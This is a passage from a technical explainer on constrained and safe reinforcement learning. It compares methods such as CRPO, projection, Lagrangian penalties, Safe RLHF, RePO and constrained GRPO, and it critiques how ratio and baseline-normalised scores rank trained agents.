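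CRPO reacts to the cost limit without the delay of a Lagrange multiplier. In the earlier PPO-Lagrangian example, the cost fell from 60 to 50, 38 and 20, but λ was still high enough in the last round to discourage the shortcut. At the same costs, CRPO would take three steps to reduce cost and then immediately return to increasing reward.

Xu and colleagues prove that the shortfall in return and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Halving the bound on excess cost therefore takes four times as many updates. The best bound they cite for a Lagrangian method with neural networks shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many. The proof covers a policy picked at random from the rounds in which the cost was within the tolerance, not the last policy.

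In tests on balancing a pole and swinging a two-link arm, each with two cost limits, CRPO followed the limits closely. A Lagrangian method with a tuned learning rate fluctuated above and below them and earned less reward. Both tasks are simple, and the Lagrangian method used the ordinary update without PID control.

The tolerance η was 0.5 in both tasks, and Xu and colleagues found similar results over a wide range of η values. The tolerance still affects what the agent learns, because with a limit of d = 25 and η = 0.5, CRPO keeps raising return even when the cost is 25.4. A designer who needs the cost to stay below 25 should therefore train with a limit of 24.5 or less.

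CRPO can also waste updates when its cost steps reverse part of its reward steps. In the two-number example, a reward step of (0.8, 0.6) adds 8 to the cost, and a cost step of (−1, 0) removes 10. Near the limit, five reward steps and four cost steps together leave the cost unchanged and add 9 points of return. Nine CPO updates starting from a cost of 25 would add 27 points.

### Changing gradients that conflict

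Gu, Sel and colleagues argue in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that CRPO wastes training data when the policy change that raises return fastest opposes the one that lowers cost fastest. Their method, projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO), checks the angle between these two directions, called gradients. If the angle is above 90 degrees, it removes from each gradient the part that works against the other, then combines what is left.

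In the example, the reward gradient is (4, 3) and the gradient that lowers cost is (−10, 0). They conflict because following either one partly undoes the other. Removing the conflicting parts leaves (0, 3) and (−3.6, 4.8), whose average is (−1.8, 3.9). By the linear estimates, that direction raises return by 4.5 and lowers cost by 18. Averaging the original gradients gives (−3, 1.5), which lowers cost by 30 but lowers return by 7.5. The actual step would be shorter, and its effects would shrink in proportion.

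PCRPO reintroduces an exchange rate between reward and cost when it combines the two parts. With weights of 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for cost instead of 0.5 each, the same update raises return by 8.1 and lowers cost by only 3.6. The effect of these weights depends on the units of reward, as it does with a fixed penalty coefficient.

If the reward and safety gradients point in exactly opposite directions, removing the conflicting parts leaves nothing. No small change can improve both reward and safety, so the algorithm needs another rule to decide which one to give up. Gu and colleagues provide a slack setting that adjusts the emphasis on safety. They report better combinations of reward and safety than several existing methods, including on a benchmark they developed themselves.

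### Replacing unsafe actions

Action projection instead lets the policy propose an unsafe action, then replaces it before the robot carries it out. A model predicts the cost of the proposed action, and if that cost is too high, the algorithm substitutes the nearest action whose predicted cost is acceptable. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 0.9, the model predicts a cost of 0.2 + 0.5 × speed, and the limit for one step is 0.4. The algorithm reduces the speed to 0.4. If the true cost is 0.2 + 0.8 × speed, the corrected action still has a cost of 0.52, which is above the limit.

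A shield checks each proposed action against a formal description of safe behavior and blocks or replaces any that violate it. Gu and colleagues say such formal methods can rigorously ensure safety, but someone has to specify the safe states and actions, which may be difficult in real applications.

Either method can prevent useful behavior because of how its designer defines a safe action. A cautious model or rule will block some harmless shortcuts. The nearest safe action may also be a poor choice, such as slowing down in front of a hazard when turning would get the robot to the goal sooner. Ray and colleagues add that projection depends on how the designer represents actions. For example, rescaling the steering control relative to speed can change which safe action is nearest.

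*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested projection with a learned linear cost model. Most of P3O's developers worked on the paper. The goal was zero cost, and the table gives the percentage of unsafe steps after training, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | No constraint | Projection | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking under a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 27.2 |
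| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| Flying along a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 5.8 |
| Safety Gym goal | 5.4 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Driving | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The Lagrangian method was safer in four tasks, and projection was safer in one. The two methods have identical published means and confidence intervals for the cube task, so one entry may be a copying error. Zhang and colleagues attribute projection's weak results to errors in the linear model and to correcting only one step at a time. For example, a car already moving too fast to stop may have no safe action left.

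Their own method trains the policy with a hinge penalty and then corrects its actions using predictions of long-term cost. In the walking task, 0.6 per cent of steps were unsafe with both parts, 5.1 per cent with the penalty alone and 38.9 per cent with the correction alone. The correction works best when the policy already proposes nearly safe actions, and it makes choosing an action about five times slower.

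### Three ways to train a heating controller

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared projection with a fixed and a Lagrangian penalty. They used the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one policy has to control the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of commercial buildings it has not seen before. At each five-minute step, the building loses

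0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions

and the policy with the lowest average loss wins. The competition therefore ranks policies by a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues ask whether a designer should also train on that sum or instead require every zone of the building to stay within its comfortable temperature range.

The first experiments used controllers that plan with a model of the building instead of learning a policy. One controller had a hard limit on the predicted temperature, and the others had a hinge penalty of w for each degree outside the range. The table gives the loss multiplied by 1,000.

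| Controller | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A large enough penalty gave the same result as the hard limit, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. The penalty is large enough when its weight exceeds the optimal Lagrange multiplier, also called the shadow price. Lowering the weight w from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training scenarios raised the comfort loss by 1.47 and reduced the weighted energy and carbon cost by 0.22. Each unit of comfort given up saved about 0.15, roughly a quarter of the 0.6 that the competition subtracts for it.

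When Chen and colleagues scored the same runs with a comfort weight below 0.15, a suitable penalty beat the hard limit. The margin was 28 per cent at a comfort weight of 0.006. The penalty that did best on the training scenarios, w = 10,000, was 3.9 per cent worse than the hard limit on the unseen buildings overall and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price depends on the building and climate.

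They then trained PPO in three ways, with the same network and the same information about the building:

- The fixed penalty used the competition's weighted sum as the reward.
- The Lagrangian penalty multiplied the comfort term by λ, which started at 1 and rose while the average comfort loss was above a threshold.
- Projection replaced each action with the nearest one that the model predicted would keep the zone within its range. If there was none, the original action went ahead.

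The table gives the comfort loss and then the combined energy and carbon cost, both weighted and multiplied by 1,000. The second number is the published total minus the published comfort loss. The figures are averages over three runs up to 400,000 steps and two runs after that, on four scenarios that Chen and colleagues kept out of training.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
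|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 71.9 | 0.14 / 61.3 |
| 150,000 | 11.3 / 57.5 | 8.7 / 58.4 | 0.12 / 53.9 |
| 400,000 | 5.7 / 44.2 | 2.2 / 44.4 | 0.10 / 43.6 |
| 1,200,000 | 10.1 / 38.6 | 0.6 / 37.2 | 0.12 / 39.9 |
| 3,000,000 | 21.2 / 25.9 | 1.6 / 26.4 | 0.13 / 57.1 |

Projection kept violations low from the start, when the other two learners had about 150 times as much comfort loss. By the end, the Lagrangian learner had the lowest total, at 28.0. Its energy and carbon cost was almost the same as the fixed-penalty learner's, so nearly all of its advantage over that learner came from lower comfort loss.

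Projection became much worse at saving energy after about 1.3 million steps, although comfort stayed good. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. One possibility is that PPO credits the result to the action the policy proposed, although the building received a different one.

The fixed penalty of 0.6 failed even though it was well above the shadow price, which means that the policy with the lowest loss should also meet the requirement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too weak because all zones shared one reward. In the Lagrangian runs, λ had reached 50 and 61 by the end and was still rising. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty that large, so the Lagrangian learner may have done better because its penalty was large, not because it was adjustable.

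All three learners also did much worse than the planning controller with a hard limit. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the controller's loss was 11.85, while the learners' losses after 1.2 million steps were 58.5 with the fixed penalty, 35.4 with the Lagrangian and 49.9 with projection.

Chen and colleagues recommend a penalty when a requirement is worth less than what must be given up to meet it, or when no model can predict which actions will meet it. If the requirement is worth more and a good model exists, a hard limit performs as well as the best penalty and needs no tuning. For learned policies, projection suits cases where violations early in training matter, and a Lagrangian penalty may do better with longer training. All the evidence comes from one simulator, and only two runs of each learner went beyond 400,000 steps.

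A hard limit also needs a fallback for when no action can meet it, such as while a cold building is warming up. The planning controller then minimizes the violation and compares energy use only to break ties.

### Optimising safety before return

That fallback is a lexicographic rule, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the agent minimises cost first and maximises return only among the safest policies. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that such an objective assumes even an infinitesimal gain in the first priority outweighs a large gain in the second.

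Among the five robots, strict lexicographic optimisation selects D, which stands still. It would select D even over a robot with a return of 24 and a cost of 0.01. The rule needs no cost limit. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues consider this an advantage when designers don't know what level of safety is achievable. But the result is useful only if one of the safest policies also does the task.

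One version of their method predicts the future cost and return of every action. It keeps the actions whose cost is within a tolerance τ of the lowest, then chooses the one with the highest return, treating returns within τ of the highest as tied. Suppose a robot can stop, take a detour or drive through a hazard, with predicted costs of 0, 0.3 and 2 and predicted returns of 0, 5 and 9. It stops if τ is 0.1, takes the detour if τ is 0.5 and drives through the hazard if τ is 2.

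The tolerance τ allows the agent to trade some safety for return at every decision. Skalse and colleagues prove that the discounted cost of the learned policy is at most τ/(1 − γ) above the minimum. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.5, that allows 50 extra units of cost. A strict lexicographic result requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which designers generally can't know in advance. The method also doesn't guarantee safety during training.

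Skalse and colleagues' other version updates the policy with gradients. It requires safety to stay within a small tolerance of the best level found so far and enforces this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. Each update then follows a weighted sum of the objectives with coefficients that change during training, so the strict priority holds only for the policy that training converges to.

Adding a threshold lets the agent incur an acceptable amount of cost. If any cost up to 25 counts as equally safe, the best of the five robots is B, as in the CMDP. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the Bellman optimality equation, which expresses an action's value in terms of the best action that can follow it, does not hold for these problems. Thresholded versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on that equation, therefore lack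 Q-learning's theoretical guarantees.

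## Combining helpfulness and safety scores when training language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the user's prompt plus the text it has written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a second network learns to predict their choices. The second network's score for a response is the reward. The model receives it once, when the response ends, so the return is the average score over prompts and responses.

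In Safety Gym, the simulator counts the steps that a robot spends inside hazards. Conversations have no such automatic count of harm, so developers who want a separate cost have to learn it from human judgements too.

### Learning two scores from comparisons

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized answer. The second response is more helpful but also more harmful. An annotator who can state only one preference has to decide how much harm the extra help is worth, and the data contain only the final choice. Annotators may well weigh harm against help differently, and a network trained on their choices learns a mixture of these trade-offs that nobody can adjust afterwards.

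Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each response as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The difference was larger in spot checks, where the researchers approved at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements but less than 80 per cent of the single ones.

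A network trained only on the helpfulness rankings would predict harm poorly. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the annotation method Dai and colleagues followed, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label.

The reward model assigns each response a score R. It estimates the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as

σ(R_1 − R_2), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

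A lead of 1 point means a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points means 88 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. This is harmless for a reward but a problem for a cost, because a cost limit needs a fixed zero.

Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to set the zero point of the cost. Their cost model learns from the harm rankings in the same way, but it is also trained to predict whether each response is harmful, with probability σ(C). A response with C = 2 has an estimated 88 per cent chance of being harmful, one with C = −2 has a 12 per cent chance, and zero is the boundary between safe and harmful. When they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

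*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 language models, also describes separate networks for helpfulness and safety. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety network picked the annotators' preferred response 64.5 per cent of the time, and the helpfulness network 62.8 per cent. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety network did so 56.2 per cent of the time, and the helpfulness network 63.2 per cent. The safety network was thus only slightly more accurate on the safety data overall, but the gap was wider where annotators had marked one response as significantly better. On those comparisons, the safety network was right 94.3 per cent of the time and the helpfulness network 89.9 per cent.

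### Switching, subtracting and adjusting

Llama 2's training uses one score or the other for each response:

- the safety score, if developers have flagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score, in all other cases

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and a high safety score means a safe response. Training then rescales the chosen score to a wider range and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty makes it harder for the model to exploit errors in the learned scores.

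The second rule is the weighted sum with a fixed β, and the third, Safe RLHF, is a Lagrangian method.

The table applies the first two rules to three invented responses to the same prompt. For Llama 2's rule, the function σ converts R and C to scores between 0 and 1. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

| Response | R | C | Llama 2, ordinary prompt | Llama 2, flagged prompt | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
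|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with a dangerous step | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | **1.8** | 0 | −8 |
| Full and safe | 1 | −2 | **0.73** | 0.88 | 1.2 | **3** | 11 |
| Refusal | −3 | −5 | 0.05 | **0.99** | −2.5 | 2 | **22** |

On an ordinary prompt, Llama 2's rule ranks the full and safe response first, but it ranks the dangerous response above the refusal. It does so because it compares the dangerous response's safety score with the refusal's helpfulness score. On a flagged prompt, the rule ignores helpfulness, so the refusal ranks above a response that is both safe and useful.

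The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but these were only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. If the prompt is not flagged, an unsafe response above the threshold receives its full helpfulness score.

The weighted sum is highest for the dangerous response when β is below 0.25 and for the refusal when β is above 1.33. Because C can be negative, the refusal gains 25 points for safety at β = 5, far more than the 3 it loses for being unhelpful. In Safety Gym, the cost is never negative, so no policy can gain points this way.

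Dai and colleagues first state their aim as a cost C ≤ 0 for every response. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost over prompts and responses instead. The limit was 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two.

Their update changes the logarithm of λ by the learning rate times λ times the average cost's excess over the limit. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.05, but from 10 to 16.5. The multiplier therefore changes faster as it grows, and it never reaches zero. As in PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm divides the combined signal by 1 + λ. Dai and colleagues put half of the drift penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so its total influence doesn't depend on λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update and division for models that also take images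 as input.

### Safe RLHF and seven fixed coefficients

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round they generated responses, had people annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B.

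To test whether adjusting λ mattered, the researchers trained other models on the weighted sum with β fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They call this reward shaping, although the cost term isn't a hint to guide learning. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

| Fixed β | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Too much weight on helpfulness, at the expense of harmlessness |
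| 1 and 2 | Smaller improvements than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Too much weight on harmlessness, at the expense of helpfulness |

Dai and colleagues plot the win rates but don't list them, so the size of Safe RLHF's advantage is hard to tell. Their evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that a fixed ratio can't resolve the tension between the two objectives. Under the assumptions of the zero-duality-gap theorem, some fixed coefficient makes the constrained optimum at least tie for the highest score. The shortfall at coefficients of 1 and 2 could come from the wide spacing of the seven values tested or from how training proceeds. The comparison also dates from 2023 and covers only one small model, which was older than Llama 2.

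### Very safe responses that offset harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object to the limit on average cost. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though its second response is harmful. They call this safety compensation.

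A stricter limit doesn't rule it out. The same model fails at a limit of −3, but it would pass if its first response were even safer, with a cost of −12, and its second were unchanged, because the average cost would then be −3.5.

The multiplier λ connects the two prompts. While the average is below the limit, λ falls, which reduces the penalty on the harmful response. The cautious response to the other prompt does not benefit the user who receives the harmful one.

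Rectified policy optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, trains on

R − λ · max(0, C)

This is the hinge applied to each episode's cost, where an episode is one response and the limit is zero. In the example, the two excesses are 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, so λ rises however the model responds to the first prompt.

In each update, RePO sorts the responses into safe and unsafe. It increases reward and ignores cost for the safe responses, and uses the same combined advantage as PPO-Lagrangian for the unsafe ones. RePO has to sort by the cost itself, not the cost advantage, because a response with a negative cost advantage is less harmful than usual but may still be harmful.

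Because an excess can't be negative, λ never falls, so Peng and colleagues cap it, at 15 for Alpaca-7B. They prove that their formulation is equivalent to enforcing the limit on every response, but the proof assumes that λ can grow without bound. With a cap, a harmful response can still score higher than a safe one if its reward is high enough.

Peng and colleagues first tested prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. After further training with the average limit, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds.

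They then compared finished models. The first three measures came from the reward and cost models, and the last came from GPT-4o's judgments, mostly on different prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
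| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the fifth row, Safe RLHF brought the average cost well below zero, but nearly a quarter of the responses were still harmful by the cost model's measure. RePO cut that share to 8.5 per cent without reducing helpfulness.

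The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hinge, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Llama 3.2, the language model's learning rate was 2.5 times as high under RePO as under Safe RLHF. For Alpaca-7B, they used the model that Dai and colleagues had released instead of training their own. They also graded the responses with the same cost model that was used in training. GPT-4o still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

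Other papers change the constraint or move the trade-off out of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on average cost, and proposes a constraint that holds with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes going back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

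### Adding the scores before or after normalising

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and the algorithm normalises their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. GRPO uses the normalised score as the advantage, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict future reward. A developer with both a reward and a cost can either add them and normalise the sum, or normalise each one and then add them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order matters.

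Suppose the weights are 0.99 on reward and 0.01 on cost. The model writes four responses to a prompt, each with a reward of 1. One response is harmful and has a cost of 1, while the other three have a cost of 0.

| Order | Advantage of each safe response | Advantage of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Normalise, then add | 0.006 | −0.017 |

When the developer adds the scores before normalizing, the combined scores are 0.99 for the safe responses and 0.98 for the harmful one. The rewards are all equal, so only the cost creates variation, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that variation up to a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.5 on cost would give the same advantages as 0.01.

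Girgis and colleagues derive the general rule. If the developer adds first, the effective weight on each normalised signal is

intended weight × standard deviation of that signal / standard deviation of the sum

The influence of cost therefore depends on how much reward and cost vary within the group and how they are correlated. With several costs, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weights on all the others. If the developer normalises the scores before combining them, the effective weights are the intended ones.

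Adding the weighted reward and cost before normalising divides both by the same number within a group, so their relative weight stays the same. Normalising each one first changes that relative weight from group to group. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian objective exactly. That is a real drawback if we know how much harm should count against helpfulness. If the aim is to keep harm within a limit, the multiplier has no meaning of its own, and it matters more that raising it has a predictable effect.

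They measured the effect with fixed weights in a game where an agent has to reach a goal on a 10 by 10 grid. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent incurs costs for stepping on lava and for letting its battery run low. They tried nine lava weights from 0 to 1, each with battery weights of 0 and 0.1, and tested the trained agents over 1,000 episodes.

When the scores were added before being normalised, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely. Raising this weight further changed little, and the battery weight did not affect how the agent treated lava. When the scores were normalised before being added, contact with lava fell gradually as the lava weight rose. The agent also reached the goal more often, and results varied less between random seeds.

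The same thing happened when the multipliers were adjusted during training, with a limit of 1 per cent on each kind of violation. Adding the scores before normalising them drove both violation rates to almost zero early on, even though the multipliers were small. When the scores were normalised first, the agent could use the 1 per cent it was allowed.

Girgis and colleagues trained language models on school mathematics problems but did not test helpfulness against harm. They rewarded short responses and placed constraints on wrong answers, bad formatting and answers that weren't whole numbers.

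| Model size | Add, then normalise: correct / length in tokens | Normalise, then add: correct / length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% / 247 | 71.2% / 293 |
| 3 billion | 75.1% / 335 | 80.2% / 350 |
| 7 billion | 73.1% / 120 | 88.7% / 257 |

The effect is clearest in the largest model. When Girgis and colleagues added the scores first, the model shortened its responses to 120 tokens and got more than a quarter of the problems wrong. Trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a model of the same size gave 328-token responses and reached 89.1 per cent accuracy.

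Normalising first doesn't ensure that the model meets its limits. In a driving test, Girgis and colleagues required the planned route to stay on the drivable area in 99 per cent of cases. In scenes from real recordings, it did so in 92.8 per cent of cases when they normalised first and 88.7 per cent when they added first. In harder synthetic scenes, the figures fell to 83.0 and 78.4 per cent.

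## Single scores for ranking trained agents

A weighted sum could rank trained agents if everyone agreed on one coefficient, but people rarely know what it should be. Many researchers therefore avoid choosing one by dividing return by cost, averaging normalised results over many tasks, or multiplying a measure of progress by a penalty for violations. These scores still trade return against harm, at a rate that depends on details such as the zero point of the reward, the baseline algorithm or the length of the test route.

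### Dividing return by cost

The reward-to-cost ratio is R / C, the return an agent earns for each unit of cost. One advantage it has over the weighted sum is that the units of reward don't affect the ranking. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, multiplies every ratio by ten. However, adding a constant to every return can change the ranking. The last two columns below show the five robots' ratios after adding 10 points to each return and after subtracting 21.

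| Policy | R | C | R / C | (R + 10) / C | (R − 21) / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | **0.15** |
| B | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| C | 14 | 5 | **2.80** | 4.80 | −1.40 |
| D | 0 | 0 | undefined | **infinite** | minus infinity |
| E | 17 | 15 | 1.13 | 1.80 | −0.27 |

With the original returns, C has the highest ratio, 2.8. B, the best feasible robot at a cost limit of 25, ranks below both C and E. D has no ratio, because zero divided by zero is undefined. If the designer gives every robot an extra 0.01 points per step, each return rises by 10 over the 1,000 steps of an episode. The robots' behavior does not change, but D, which does nothing, now earns 10 points with zero safety cost, so its ratio becomes infinite.

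If the designer instead subtracts 0.021 points per step, A ranks first by ratio, although its cost is more than twice the limit. When returns are negative, extra harm improves the ratio. C's ratio in the last column is −7 / 5 = −1.4, and it would rise to −0.7 if C spent 10 steps in hazards for the same return. Shifting the reward by a constant per step does not change the rankings given by the weighted sum and the CMDP, because returns affect those rankings only through their differences.

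Ranking by ratio also implies a penalty coefficient. C's ratio of 2.8 is the β at which C and D tied under the weighted sum, with A, B and E already below zero. The agent with the highest ratio is the one whose weighted sum falls to zero at the highest β. This is a very cautious way to choose a coefficient, and it favours agents that do very little. A robot that earned 0.3 points per episode and entered a hazard for one step in every ten episodes would have a ratio of 3, which is higher than C's. Ratios are also unreliable when the cost is low. If a short test happened to measure C's cost as 4 or 6 instead of 5, its ratio would be 3.5 or 2.3.

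*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) uses the ratio to compare agents when neither dominates the other. The method first trains a recovery policy that steers a robot away from danger. While the robot learns its task, the recovery policy takes over whenever the predicted risk of the next action is too high. In two versions of the method, the robot also earns extra reward for choosing actions similar to the recovery policy's in risky places. Wang and colleagues then switched off the recovery policy and tested what the robots had learned in a navigation task built on Safety Gym. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the effect of subtracting 21 points from every return.

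| Training | Return | Cost | R / C | (R − 21) / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 22.136 | 15.84 | 1.397 | 0.07 |
| Recovery policy | 23.682 | 8.0 | 2.960 | **0.34** |
| With auxiliary reward, sigmoid version | 22.212 | 4.32 | **5.142** | 0.28 |
| With auxiliary reward, Gaussian version | 22.590 | 5.8 | 3.895 | 0.27 |

All three recovery methods dominate unconstrained training, so no ratio is needed to rank them above it, but none of the three dominates another. The ratio ranks the sigmoid version first, which is reasonable because it has 46 per cent less cost than the plain recovery method and only 6 per cent less return. But this ranking depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Subtracting 0.021 points from the reward at each step would move the plain recovery method from third place to first. That method would also be the best of the four under the CMDP with a cost limit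 of 10.

Wang and colleagues use two more ratios to compare whole training runs. One is the maximum return during training divided by the maximum cost, and the other is the average return divided by the average cost. The Gaussian version ranks first on the maximum-based ratio with 1.421, while the sigmoid version ranks third with 1.054, behind the plain recovery method. On the average-based ratio, the sigmoid version ranks first with 2.675, just ahead of the Gaussian version's 2.669. The maximum-based ratio is harder to interpret because the highest return may come late in training and the highest cost early, in which case the ratio doesn't describe the agent at any single point in training.

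Ji and colleagues use a ratio to compare their SafePO library with other implementations of the same algorithms. They express return as a share of PPO's and cost as a share of the limit, average each over ten tasks, and divide average return by average cost. For TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO scores 0.51 and a library called RL-Safety-Algorithms scores 0.46. However, SafePO's agents exceeded the cost limit in five of the ten tasks, compared with two for the other library's agents, and in one task their cost was 2.38 times the limit. The ratio doesn't show that any violations occurred. SafePO's agents may still be the better choice for someone who can accept the violations, because their average normalised return was 0.52, compared with 0.38. The ratio also rises with every reduction in cost, although Ji and colleagues state in the same table that lower cost is better only above the limit.

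### Dividing by a baseline

Raw returns from different tasks can't be meaningfully averaged. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, a good return was about 1,700 in the Hopper task and about 5 in PointPush1, so the average would hardly depend on PointPush1. The usual remedy is to divide each return by the return of a standard algorithm on the same task, so that an agent that matches the algorithm scores 1 on every task.

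The choice of baseline determines how much each task counts toward the score. Suppose agents X and Y have the returns below on two tasks. PPO's returns are 30 and 10, and TRPO's are 25 and 16.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, divided by PPO | Average, divided by TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 4 | 0.60 | **0.61** |
| Y | 15 | 8 | **0.65** | 0.55 |

Dividing by PPO's return makes a point in task 2 count three times as much as a point in task 1, while dividing by TRPO's makes it count 1.6 times as much. X is 9 points ahead in task 1 and 4 behind in task 2, so it wins whenever a point in task 2 counts less than 2.25 times as much as a point in task 1. X therefore wins with TRPO as the baseline and loses with PPO. Dividing by a baseline's return gives more weight to tasks on which the baseline did badly, and nobody chose those weights to reflect the importance of the tasks.

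Ji and colleagues trained two Lagrangian methods, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, on 20 navigation tasks and divided each return by PPO's. RCPO averages 0.78 over all 20 tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.64, but RCPO's lead comes entirely from PointPush1, where a small robot pushes a box and RCPO's normalised return was 5.30. Without that task, TRPO-Lagrangian leads by 0.63 to 0.55. PPO presumably learned PointPush1 poorly, which made the divisor small.

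Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, avoid this problem with a cap. GUARD is a benchmark with eight types of robot, including arms, a drone and several walkers, and it compares each algorithm with unconstrained TRPO:

- normalised return = min(return / TRPO's return, 1)
- normalised cost = cost / TRPO's cost
- normalised cost rate = cost rate / TRPO's cost rate

The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. With the same cap applied to Ji and colleagues' figures, TRPO-Lagrangian would score 0.55 and RCPO 0.50. One drawback of the cap is that an agent with twice TRPO's return gets no more credit than one that matches it.

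Division also fails when returns are negative. Zhao and colleagues therefore shift all the values above zero, based on the lowest value in the same experiment. This makes each agent's score depend on how badly the worst agent did. Suppose TRPO's return is 10, a second agent's is 5 and a third's is −10. Without the third agent, the second scores 5 / 10 = 0.5. If including the third agent raises every return by 10, the second scores 15 / 20 = 0.75.

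GUARD's cost limit is zero for every method, so dividing cost by the limit is impossible. Dividing by TRPO's cost is possible, but the result has no link to an acceptable level of harm. A normalised cost of 0.1 means 1 unsafe step per episode if TRPO had 10, and 30 unsafe steps if TRPO had 300.

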